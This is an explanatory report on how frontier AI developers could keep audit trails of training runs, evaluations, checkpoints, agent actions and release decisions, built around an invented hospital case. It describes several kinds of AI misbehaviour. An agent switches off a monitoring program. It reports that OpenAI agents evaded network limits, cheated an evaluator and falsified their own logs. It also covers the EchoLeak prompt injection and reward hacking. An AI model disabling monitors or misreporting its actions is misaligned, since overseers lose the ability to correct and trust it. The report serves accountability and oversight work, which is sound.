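# Audit trails for safety decisions at AI developers

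## What an audit trail is and why AI developers are asked to keep one

An audit trail is a chronological record of events and decisions that an organisation keeps so that a reviewer can later reconstruct who did what, when and why. Such records are common in finance and drug manufacturing. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for payment cards, defines an audit trail as a record that outsiders can verify independently and use to reconstruct a transaction from start to finish. The term is narrower in computer security, where NIST's *An Introduction to Computer Security*, a handbook from the US standards institute, describes an audit trail as a series of records of computer events, such as the activity of an application or its users. The proposals for AI cover both computer events and the choices of engineers, managers and directors.

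Since 2020, researchers have proposed that AI companies keep audit trails, and the discussion now centres on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators and some developers have taken up parts of the idea. The trail would cover what a company trained, tested, decided and released, who approved each step, and why. At present, outsiders learn about this mostly from documents that the company writes for publication.

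### An invented case

Suppose a frontier developer releases a model in March. A hospital group uses it as an agent, meaning the model acts on the group's computers by itself, to maintain the software that passes laboratory results to doctors. One night in June, a monitoring program keeps interrupting the agent as it works through a queue of failed tasks, so the agent switches the program off. For nine hours no abnormal result reaches a doctor, and two patients are seriously harmed.

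In August an investigator from the health regulator writes to ask the developer which version of the model was running that night, what the developer's tests had shown about the model switching off safeguards, who approved the release, and what that person knew at the time. She already has the report the developer published in March, but its only relevant sentence says that the model rarely took actions its user had not authorised.

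| The investigator's question | What she can learn from the published report | What she needs from inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Which version was running? | The model's name and release date | The exact version in service that night, with a log of changes since March |
| What had the tests shown? | Headline results | The number of trials, the version that the testers ran, and the raw results |
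| Who approved the release? | That the company approved it | A name, a date and any conditions |
| What did the approver know? | The reasons the company chose to publish | The evidence in front of the approver, and any objection from staff |

Developers often change a model without changing its name, so the name alone does not identify the version. In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, which was already in wide use, made the model excessively flattering. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. The company suspected that several changes had done harm in combination, although each had looked beneficial alone. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep a change log for every new version, covering training data, feedback, learning methods and the surrounding software.

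Ezell and colleagues also use a real incident to show what outsiders cannot learn from public information. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant give away confidential data without any action by the user. The three researchers could tell from the public advisories what happened and that the filters had failed, but not why. To find out why, an investigator would need the logs of the email and the model's outputs, the model's written reasoning, and the change logs for both the original defences and the repair.

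Evidence may also be deleted before an investigator asks for it. When the paper was written, Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Under a 30-day rule, a letter sent in August about a night in June would arrive after the most useful evidence had been deleted, unless someone had already flagged the incident.

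Product logs don't cover much of the remaining evidence. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists unredacted minutes of board and risk committees, and raw logs from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It also suggests a way to check a company's safety framework, the published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a threshold. The auditor looks for documented cases in which the framework stopped or materially changed a decision. A published report may describe the framework at length and still not show whether any such case exists.

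### What sets an audit trail apart from other safety documents

An audit trail would serve a different purpose from the many documents AI companies already produce, though it is fair to object that it would add to them.

A system card is a developer's summary of a model's abilities, tests and limitations, written for the model's release. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls such documents "curated and static" because staff compile them by hand from internal notes and each one describes the model at a single point in time. An investigator can use a card to establish what the company told the public, but not to find out what it left out.

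Engineering logs have nearly the opposite weakness. Experiment-tracking software records the settings, data versions, code versions and scores of each training run, because engineers need them to repeat a result or find a fault. Ojewale and colleagues observe that these tools usually omit who approved a change, under what conditions and why. In the hospital case, the logs might show the minute the May update went live but not who approved it.

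A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear industry and other safety-critical industries use them. The people who write a safety case select the evidence that bears on their conclusion, but an audit trail should also include failed tests and objections that management overruled. A reviewer can use the two together by looking in the audit trail for the entries that support each claim in the safety case.

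Machines can generate some entries in an audit trail, such as the start of a training run, but others have to come from people. A decision record states a choice, who made it, the evidence, the alternatives, the conditions and any dissent. A risk acceptance records a named person's decision to go ahead although a stated risk remains. A waiver is a limited exception to a safety rule. A signed statement is a person's formal assertion that something is true, such as that testing was complete.

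### From training to release

These entries would arise as a company develops and runs a model, a process that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides into six stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. As training proceeds, they save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's numerical parameters at one moment. They then refine the base model in post-training, for instance by rewarding desirable answers. Next, engineers combine the model with other components, such as filters and web access, to make a usable system. The company deploys that system, then monitors and updates it.

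Deployment includes internal use, in which a company runs a model for its own staff before releasing it to the public, or without ever releasing it. During post-training, developers typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. An evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do or tends to do that informs a safety decision, may therefore concern a different checkpoint from the one the company ships.

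A record of the release decision alone would miss most of the decisions that matter. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Earlier ones include which evaluations to run, which training environments to filter and which incidents to class as minor.

Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a brief from a scientific panel set up by the UN, report that between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator, and compromised parts of the systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. A dated record of who saw the traffic and how they classified it would let a reviewer tell whether engineers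 misread the sign or someone set aside a warning. It is much less clear whether the record would have led to an earlier discovery, since someone would still have had to read the entries and connect them.

### How the proposal developed

The idea entered the AI literature through internal auditing. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, January 2020) set out a procedure in which a dedicated team of employees examines a product before launch. The team defines the scope of the audit, maps the people and systems involved, collects documents, tests the product, and considers whether to proceed. The documents go into an "algorithmic design history file", which should let a reader reconstruct the key decisions and events of development. This file is based on a practice in medicine, where US federal rules require device makers to document every stage of design, including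 reviews, changes and risk assessments, in a design history file.

Raji and colleagues started inside the company because outside auditors could typically query a finished model through its public interface but could not see the intermediate models or the training data. They acknowledged that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit. They also found that documents are sometimes missing, in which case the auditor may require the product team to write them retroactively or may write them herself. This is sensible for improving a product, but a document written afterwards is much weaker evidence of what people knew when they decided. Later versions of the proposal put more weight on recording things at the time.

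Three months later, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) proposed the audit trail as a way for outsiders to check what developers claim. It argued that AI systems lacked traceable logs of the steps in their design, development and operation, so nobody could hold developers to later statements about them. The trail could run from the first definition of a system's purpose to the analysis of an accident. The paper compared it with the flight data recorder on a commercial aircraft. That comparison fits a system's operation better than its development, because a flight recorder captures the aircraft's behaviour and not the manufacturer's decision to certify it. The medical design file is a closer precedent for records of development.

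Brundage and colleagues recommended that standards bodies work with academia and industry on audit-trail requirements for safety-critical uses of AI. They noted that other industries already had such standards but AI did not, and that any design would have to trade off efficiency, completeness and protection against tampering. They did not specify what an entry should contain.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) calls for a broader audit trail and gives a legal reason to keep one. It asks frontier developers to document every capability they discover and every safety measure they take throughout development, and to write a safety case for each major release, covering any unexpected capabilities. It argues that dangerous abilities can emerge during training, and that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods where regulators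 cannot see them.

The legal argument starts from US negligence law, under which a court may ask what was reasonable even if the whole industry does less. In 1932, a court held the owner of a tugboat negligent for not carrying a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a voluntary standard such as NIST's framework for managing AI risk can become evidence of reasonable care. A developer with thorough records could then prove it had met the standard, and Kierans and colleagues conclude that documentation serves the company's own interest.

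That conclusion seems too confident. A file that proves diligence in one lawsuit can prove in another that managers knew of a hazard and went ahead, so a company that expects the second kind of lawsuit has a reason to write less down. The claim rests on analogies with nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, not on measurements of what records have cost or saved AI developers. Nuclear energy is also a cautionary example, because serious safety problems persisted in Japan before the Fukushima disaster despite formal compliance procedures, through what researchers have called "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

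In January 2026 Ojewale and colleagues published the first detailed design, with working software, for a single ledger that links technical events to the approvals and waivers behind them. They note that a trail establishes the order of events, but people still have to work out the causes. In October 2026 Rosenbacke and colleagues published the newest version of the proposal, which is simpler and which one company could adopt without waiting for its rivals or for a law. They ask for a named person on every consequential decision, and for a record, made before anyone acts on the decision, of who challenged it and what they said.

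### What makes a trail worth relying on

Return to the hospital investigator, and suppose that the developer does hand over an audit trail. Whether it helps her depends on four properties.

An audit trail has to contain the right information. Even a flawless log of training settings won't help someone reviewing a model update if it doesn't name the person who approved the update or link the test results to the version in use.

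The record must also be unaltered. After two patients come to harm, somebody at the company may be tempted to soften an entry from February. Designers therefore make records tamper-evident, meaning a reviewer can detect a later change even if nothing prevented it.

An entry can also be false from the day it is written. A tester might record a test as complete when nobody ran it, and tamper-evidence would not expose this because it only reveals later changes. Software can make false entries too. In the OpenAI incident, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, agents under evaluation falsified their own activity logs. Checking whether an entry is true therefore requires evidence from outside the record.

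Completeness, meaning that the record contains everything it should, is probably the hardest property to establish. Suppose an engineer objected to the release in a conversation and no one entered the objection. Every entry in the record could be accurate and untouched, with nothing to indicate a gap. Ojewale and colleagues say that their integrity check establishes completeness only relative to the stored log.

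Even a record with all four properties doesn't help an investigator if the company can refuse to show it. Making the record public also has risks, since it may contain trade secrets, patients' data, or the names of junior staff who objected. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give an independent supervisor the full record, including the names of those who challenged a decision. The public would learn that the record exists, who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened afterwards.

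## Recording training runs and evaluation results

An investigator can use only what someone recorded, so designing an audit trail starts with listing the events to record and the details to keep about each one. Ojewale and colleagues provide such a list for language models, covering the stages from raw data to daily use.

### From data to monitoring

For each source of training text, the developer records where the text came from, how it collected the text, and what licence or restriction applies. It also records how engineers removed duplicates and filtered the material, and gives each finished dataset a version number. If a source later turns out to contain stolen patient records, the developer can look up which models it trained on that source.

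Ojewale and colleagues want each released checkpoint to be traceable to its dataset versions and to training settings detailed enough for someone to repeat the run. If people wrote or ranked example answers, the trail should include the origin of that feedback and any reward model, a second model that learns from the feedback and scores answers during training.

A company that starts from another firm's model records the exact version, how it obtained the model, the licence and the intended use. It may then change the model's behaviour without training it, by editing the prompt, the tools or the safety filters. The company would also record a version number, date and author for each of these changes. In the hospital case, one new line in the agent's standing instructions could have mattered as much as a new round of training.

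An evaluation entry holds the results, the test material and the limitations people knew of when they approved the model. A deployment entry links the approved version to a particular service and lists the service's start date, prompts, tools and filters, and the people who could change or withdraw it. The deployment entry needs enough detail for a reviewer to tell when a change in configuration could explain a change in behaviour, but it doesn't need every minor setting.

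After release, the developer adds the results of recurring checks to the trail. For each incident, it records when someone noticed the problem, who assessed it, what evidence they consulted and what they decided. The developer should also record which logs it keeps and for how long, so that the hospital investigator can tell whether an ordinary deletion rule explains a missing transcript from June.

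### One format for every event

Ojewale and colleagues use a single format for all these events. The table below shows it filled in for the update that reached the hospital in May.

| Field | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| event_id | Unique label for the entry | 88213 |
| timestamp | Date and time | 14 May 2026, 02:10 UTC |
| system | Software in which the event occurred | Release pipeline |
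| actor | Who or what acted | Release engineer 41 |
| event_type | Kind of event | DeploymentCompleted |
| model_id, dataset_id, deployment_id | Identifiers that link entries to each other | m4.1.3, d209, hospital-agent-2 |
| details | Anything specific to this kind of event | Standing instructions, version 17 |
| prev_hash, curr_hash, optional signature | Integrity fields, which expose later changes to the record | Two hashes |

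The investigator would start from the deployment identifier, find the model version that served the hospital that night, and use the model identifier to look up its tests. A regulator or an industry could add its own requirements in what Ojewale and colleagues call a profile, for example that an approval must precede every completed deployment.

The open-source Python library llm-audit-trail automatically records some training events and evaluation results. An engineer adds a few lines of code to a training script built on Hugging Face's widely used software. The library then writes an entry when fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) starts and ends, after each pass through the data, at each evaluation, and whenever the script saves a checkpoint. Each entry includes settings such as the learning rate, batch size and random seed, along with the latest scores. A second component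 sits in front of a running model and records the timing and hashes of each request and response, with a short preview of the text if the operator allows it.

Other entries are manual. An engineer has to call a function to register a dataset, and staff enter approvals, waivers and signed statements through a command-line form. An investigator can use the hashes of requests to confirm that a transcript supplied by the hospital is genuine, but she can't recover a deleted transcript from its hash.

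### What a frontier developer would have to add

Ojewale and colleagues developed the framework around two scenarios. In one, a bank's assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. In the other, a health system finds that patients waited too long for follow-up after doctors used an assistant to draft notes. Both organisations use an existing model. The framework has a stage for pre-training but doesn't cover computing power, reinforcement-learning environments or internal use, all of which a frontier developer would need to record.

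Computing power matters partly because some laws apply only to models trained with more than a set number of operations. An entry could give the number and type of chips, the hours they ran and the resulting estimate of total operations. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, running for 30 days at 40% of capacity, perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Abandoned runs belong in the record too, because engineers may reuse their results or checkpoints.

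The developer should list every checkpoint it saves, including those it never releases. Each entry needs a hash, a link to the checkpoint it came from, and a note of what happened to it. The link is necessary because runs can branch when engineers return to an earlier checkpoint and continue with different data. Engineers may also lower the learning rate or restart after a hardware fault. Ojewale and colleagues' library records the settings in every entry, so a reviewer could see that a setting had changed, but not who changed it or why.

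In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks in an environment, such as a simulated computer with a broken program, and a scoring rule rewards success. The model can learn bad habits if the rule has mistakes. Suppose one environment gave full marks as soon as error alerts stopped. A model could earn them by switching off the monitor, which the hospital's agent did. The investigator would therefore want records of each environment's version, scoring rule, and dates of use, along with any staff reports that the model had found a shortcut.

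Each alert from training or testing needs its own entry, with the time, the rule that triggered it, the person who looked at it and how they classified it. If someone reclassifies the alert later, that should be a new entry. In the OpenAI incident, a reviewer would want the engineers' first judgement from May as well as the revised one from July.

A company can record internal use in the existing format if it treats the first use by its staff as a deployment. The entry would record which checkpoint the company's employees or agents began to use, when, and with what access to code and computers.

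### A full entry for a dangerous-capability evaluation

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for public reports, is the most detailed guide to what an evaluation entry should contain. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, and draws on consultation with 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. Unlike a public report, an internal record can also include hazardous details, under restricted access.

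The invented entry below draws on those criteria. It describes the model in the hospital case before its March release. Lengths are in tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, each about four characters long in English.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the model give a novice expert-level help with laboratory work that could serve a biological attack? |
| Plan recorded | 2 February 2026, 09:10, before any test of this checkpoint |
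| Checkpoint | Training run 7, step 184,000, with hash |
| Safeguards | Version A: refusal training removed, filters off. Version B: all release safeguards on |
| Test material | 120 open-ended questions, version 2.1, all used |
| Prompts and tools | Prompt file 14; web search, literature database and calculator; at most 16,000 tokens per answer |
| Planned attempts | 10 complete passes for each version, or 1,200 answers each |
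| Effort to draw out the capability | 180 person-hours; 14 prompts tried on an earlier checkpoint with 20 separate practice questions; no fine-tuning |
| Threshold in the plan | Version A averages below 50%: evidence that the capability is absent. 50% or more: further tests before release |
| Actor | Agent instance 7731, on a task set by a named engineer; the evaluation lead answers for the result |
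| Runs started | 21, of which 20 finished; one stopped on 9 February when web search failed at question 37 |
| Grader | Grading model, version 3; three biologists regraded 240 answers without seeing its marks and agreed on 218 |
| Raw transcripts | All 2,400 answers and the unfinished pass, in a restricted store, with hashes |
| Result, version A | 530 of 1,200 correct, or 44.2% (95% confidence interval 38% to 50%); best pass 61 of 120, or 50.8% |
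| Result, version B | 96 of 1,200 correct, or 8.0%; 1,031 refusals |
| Added 3 March | The company released step 186,500; no retest |

From this entry, the developer could truthfully publish that the model scored 44%, below the 50% threshold. Readers wouldn't know that the best pass crossed the threshold, that the average could plausibly be as high as 50%, or that the developer released a later checkpoint.

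Testing a model without safeguards estimates what a determined attacker could get after bypassing them, while testing it with safeguards shows what an ordinary user would see. Removing safeguards doesn't always raise the score. McCaslin and colleagues cite an OpenAI model that did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them, possibly because removing its refusals had damaged the model.

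The effort row is there because a low score may only show that the testers didn't try very hard. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges this possibility. The testers measured hacking ability with Mirror, a publicly available harness (software that lets a model use tools) from the company Reflection. Nobody had tuned Mirror for cybersecurity at the time, so a better harness might have produced a higher score.

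Question format can matter just as much. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a virology test on which OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3 both scored 59% when they had to pick a single correct answer. When the test's designers asked for every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, an improvement that the easier format had hidden.

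Transcripts let a reviewer check the grading and look for faults, such as a tool that failed silently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) recommends them to outside evaluators for this reason but warns that transcripts may contain hazardous information. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) provides a format that keeps each question, response and score separately, so a reviewer could see whether the 530 correct answers clustered in the most dangerous topics.

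Existing software can fill in much of the entry. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026) lists the contents of a log from Inspect, a program for running evaluations. For each task, the log holds the full instructions, the output, the grader's judgement and explanation on every point, and the number of tokens used. But the model name in the log's header is only a label. The header names a DeepSeek model, while the run objects from an offline replay name a placeholder, so an audit trail needs the checkpoint's hash.

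The shared formats can also leave out information an investigator needs. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which proposes a common format for results from many sources, requires the time the record was created but not the time of the evaluation. Someone investigating a release decision needs both, because a result that arrived after the decision can't have informed it.

### How selective reporting enters

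Selective reporting means publishing favourable results and leaving out the rest, which can be done without making a false statement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three studies and publishes only the one with a positive result.

A team can most simply produce a misleading result by discarding runs. Suppose a model should fail a safety test but has a one in five chance of passing any single run by luck. A team that runs the test five times has a 67% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>), and could report that run alone. A team may also have an innocent reason to discard a run, such as the failed web search in the example, so the record should keep each discarded run together with the reason.

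A team can also change the threshold after it sees the score. In the example, the plan compares the average with 50%. If the average had been 53%, someone might have argued that the threshold should have been 55% all along, or that a different statistic was fairer. Teams have reason to choose the statistic before the run, because the right choice is debatable. McCaslin and colleagues note that the maximum may deserve extra weight for dangerous capabilities, since one hazardous answer can be enough to cause harm.

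The checkpoint a developer tests may differ from the one it releases. *ConvMemory v2* (2026), a paper on a small search model, reports such a difference. Its headline score is an average over five training runs whose checkpoints the developers didn't save, and the downloadable checkpoint came from a later export. Anyone who tests the download should expect a similar but not identical score.

A developer can expose all three by recording the plan before the run and having the evaluation software log the start of every run. A reviewer then compares the runs started with the runs reported, the threshold in the plan with the threshold in the report, and the hash of the tested checkpoint with the hash of the released one. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for AI evaluations that combines this kind of preregistration with reporting rules. *Preregistration for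 Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) suggests that research reviewers also ask how many configurations a team tried, which is why the example entry records the number of prompts, 14.

A team could still test a checkpoint informally, see the score and only then file its plan. One defence is to file the plan before the model exists, as *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) did. The researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, registered their full protocol on 25 March 2026, and applied it to six models that came out afterwards. They had also decided in advance which future models would count. A developer could likewise file its plan before training reaches the checkpoint it intends to test.

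Plans sometimes need to change, and the record should allow for that. In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), the developers of a small Tamil language model set a rule for choosing a checkpoint before their pilot runs, then found that no checkpoint met it. The later candidates failed only one item, agreeing with a user who falsely claimed that the model had earlier called itself Gemma, a Google model. The developers waived that item, chose step 700, and reported that the released model still fails it. Readers can disagree with the waiver because they know the original rule.

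None of this works if the company can backdate the plan or run tests outside the logged software.

### What published reports leave out

Public reports omit many of the details in the example entry. Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against the STREAM criteria. They chose these reports as among the most detailed available. Seven of the 23 criteria were not met by any report, even partially. The missing items included a full account of how testers drew out the model's abilities and a statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusion.

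The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partially, compared with 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini. Three reports from one season are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving. *Audit Cards* (2025) reviewed 20 evaluation reports from developers and outside organisations and found a similar weakness. The reports scored an average of 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 2 for details about the context of an evaluation, and only three described the evaluators' backgrounds.

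A much larger survey, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the problem persisted into 2026. It collected about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models and grouped them into 50,461 combinations of model, test and measure. Of these combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Every result from a test of agents lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and test, developers reported an average of 0.0% of the basic settings and outsiders 16.6%.

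These figures cover general benchmarks as well as safety tests. They measure only what reached public databases, so a developer may hold details that the survey counts as missing, though outside readers can't see them. The same caution applies to another finding by Reuel and colleagues, that none of the 635 benchmarks in the collection had a link to a preregistered plan.

The link between the tested model and the one in service is weaker still. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. Seven published numerical safety results, but only Anthropic named a fixed version that customers could also call. Some of Anthropic's results were still the highest across several internal versions. No company gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one in the safety report.

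OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking", while customers can request a version dated 7 August 2025. Abraham and Bucknall could not tell from public documents whether the two were the same. They also found that DeepSeek had kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. One person did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence, so individual scores could be wrong, but the zero result came after a deliberate search for counterexamples. At least one company has a technical fix. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash of its contents.

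Governments have begun to publish guidance on running and reporting evaluations. A NIST draft covers automated benchmark tests, from choosing objectives to reporting results. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) includes advice on designing a test protocol and running experiments to draw out a model's capabilities. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's contribution to the same international series, ISED asks evaluators to provide enough information for others to understand and trust a result. Guidance on reporting will only help if the developer has recorded the details.

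### When an AI agent is the actor

AI agents now do much of the engineering at frontier developers, including writing test code and starting runs, so the actor field in a log often needs more than one name. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that when an agent uses a service on someone's behalf, the log often shows the action as that person's own. An investigator then can't tell whether an engineer typed a command or an agent chose it. The paper proposes a credential that identifies both the person who delegated the task and the agent that carried it out.

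Agents also delegate to each other. Suppose an engineer asks agent A to test a checkpoint, and A asks agent B to repair the grading script. If the log shows only B's edit, nobody can trace it to the engineer's request. *Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes measuring traceability as the share of actions for which a reviewer can recover the whole chain of delegation. If a reviewer can do this for 940 of 1,000 logged actions, the score is 0.94, although the other 60 might include an important edit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a log format that would preserve the chain by recording the calling agent, the receiving agent, the parent task, the permissions in use and the outcome in every entry.

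Each running copy of an agent needs its own identity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this because copies of the same agent can take different actions. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) also proposes tying each identity to a model version and configuration. This is particularly useful in evaluations, where a reviewer should be able to see whether a model from the same family as the tested model graded the answers or wrote the grading script. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automated graders favour models from their own family. The surrounding software should fill in these fields, because an agent may misreport its own actions, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026.

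A person still has to be accountable for the result. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests assigning accountability in advance to a role, such as the owner of a system, so that the company does not have to search for one decisive actor after something goes wrong. *Who Governs the Machine?* recommends a human owner for every agent. For a safety test, the evaluation lead is the natural choice, whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code.

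But one lead may be responsible for hundreds of agents, and her name in the record wouldn't show that she had looked at anything they did. The entry should therefore state separately what a person reviewed before the run, even if that was nothing. Practice may be some way behind these proposals. In November 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said that identity and logging frameworks for agents were at an early stage, and that it was too soon to know whether they would work at scale.

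### How much storage the record needs

Text takes up little space. If a developer's models produce one million transcripts a day, each 50,000 tokens long, and a token takes 4 bytes, the total is 200 gigabytes a day, or 73 terabytes a year. Storing a full year's transcripts would cost about $1,500 a month, assuming a price of $20 per terabyte per month. The 2,400 answers in the example evaluation would take up less than half a gigabyte if each were also 50,000 tokens long.

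Agent logs can be much larger, because they include files, tool outputs and the grader's explanations. The compressed Inspect log in *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* took up 112 megabytes for 40 tasks, or 2.8 megabytes per task, which is 14 times the figure assumed above. Logs of a million tasks a day at that size would come to about one petabyte (1,000 terabytes) a year. Storing that much would cost roughly $20,000 a month at the same price, which a frontier developer could also afford.

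Checkpoints take up a lot of storage. A model with one trillion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, so hourly copies over a 90-day run would need more than 4 petabytes. The developer could keep a hash of every checkpoint and full copies of only those it tested, released or used internally. Nobody can repeat a test on a deleted checkpoint, so the audit trail also needs to record the developer's choice of which checkpoints to keep.

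Developers can summarise routine material. Hourly averages are usually enough for training measurements from a finished run, and for ordinary customer traffic the developer could keep counts, version numbers and a random sample. Ojewale and colleagues favour this approach for privacy, and because a busy service can generate millions of records that people would struggle to search. Summaries are likely to lose the occasional detail that later turns out to matter, so developers should keep complete evaluation transcripts and full records of anything connected to an alert or incident, and of any agent action that changed code, permissions or the logs themselves.

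How long customer transcripts are kept matters more than how much space they take up. Keeping full transcripts for 90 days would require 18 terabytes and would probably have covered the gap between the night in June and the investigator's letter in August. It would also mean keeping patients' data three times as long as under a 30-day rule.

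## Recording decisions to train, deploy and accept risk

The evaluation entry from February records the model's score and which checkpoint the testers used, but not why anyone thought the result was good enough to release the model in March. Someone at the company weighed a delay against a risk, and unless that person wrote down the reasons, the hospital investigator has to rely on memories and chat messages.

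### What a decision record holds

A technical log records events, such as a release engineer completing a deployment at 02:10. A decision record begins earlier, with the question the company was trying to answer. The wording of that question limits the possible answers. "Should we release on 3 March?" can only be answered yes or no, while "Which permissions should the agent have at release?" allows many answers.

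The record then lists the options, including those the company rejected, with the reasons for rejecting them. It links, by version number, to the evidence the decision-maker had at the time. It states the remaining risk, meaning what could still go wrong with every planned safeguard in place. If nobody can put a number on that risk, the record should state that.

The record lists the decision-maker separately from the advisers. Anyone who disagreed can add their objection in their own words, and the decision-maker replies to it. The record also includes the decision's conditions, its expiry date, and the findings that would reverse it. Naming those findings in advance makes it harder for the company to dismiss them later.

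A warning can reach the top of a company without anyone recording a decision to accept the risk. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes e-mails that two employees sent to top executives months before the company's agents broke out of their tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to keep the release on schedule. The e-mails show that the employees objected, but a risk acceptance would have required one executive to sign a statement that the company was going ahead anyway and to give a reason.

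### Approvals, waivers and signed statements

Ojewale and colleagues provide for three kinds of entry written by people. The table shows one of each for the March release.

| Entry | Use | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Authorises a step, such as using a dataset, starting a large training run or widening a release | The chief product officer approves version m4.1.0 for release as an agent |
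| Risk waiver | Permits a departure from a standard control, for a limited time or scope | The rule that testers must use the exact checkpoint the company ships doesn't apply to the biology test until 17 March, because only 2,500 training steps separate the two |
| Signed statement | Asserts that something is true | The evaluation lead states that the record includes all 21 runs her team started |

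Each entry names its owner, gives a rationale or statement, and lists the models or deployments it applies to. It also includes any limits, such as permitted countries or user groups, and links to supporting documents. The standard fields do not include rejected options, dissent, or findings that would reverse the decision. A company could add these without rewriting the software, because the command-line form in the Python library reads its required fields from a small configuration file.

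A risk acceptance fits best as an approval that states the remaining risk, since it has no separate event of its own. If the safety framework would otherwise forbid the release, the company also needs a waiver.

A waiver is useful as evidence only if it is recorded before the departure from the rule. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, and listed several lapses. One round of evaluations had finished three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and explained that the three extra days had allowed for better testing. That may well be right, but readers have only the company's later explanation. A waiver entered before the deadline would have shown that somebody chose the delay for that reason.

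### A risk acceptance for the March release

The invented entry below concerns the behaviour that later harmed the two patients.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which permissions should m4.1.0 have when it works as an agent on customers' computers? |
| Options | A: full permissions. B: full permissions, except that the agent cannot stop any program the customer has marked as safety-critical. C: wait three weeks, retrain and retest |
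| Decision | B, with release on 3 March 2026 |
| Reasons | A leaves hospitals and utilities exposed. C breaks a delivery date agreed with four customers |
| Evidence | Test report 61: in 2,000 simulated tasks, a monitoring program interrupted the agent. The agent switched the program off in 6 (0.3%; 95% confidence interval 0.1% to 0.7%) |
| Limits of the evidence | The tests used step 184,000, and the release is step 186,500. No test used hospital software |
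| Remaining risk | The agent may disable a program that a customer forgot to mark. At a forecast 1,000 interruptions a week across all customers, and if none of the programs are marked, expect about 3 such events a week (range 1 to 7). Worst outcome: a patient dies. Probability of that outcome: unknown |
| Decision-maker | Ruth Hallam, chief product officer, 2 March 2026, 16:40 |
| Advisers | Head of security, for B; head of agent safety, for C |
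| Dissent | Head of agent safety: "Customers don't know which programs matter until one stops." Reply: account managers will go through the list with each customer |
| Conditions | No agent starts work before that conversation. The head of agent safety receives a weekly count of disabled programs |
| Expiry | 31 May 2026, or the next change to the model or its standing instructions, whichever comes first |
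| Findings that would reverse it | One disabled program at a hospital or utility, or more than 7 anywhere in a week |

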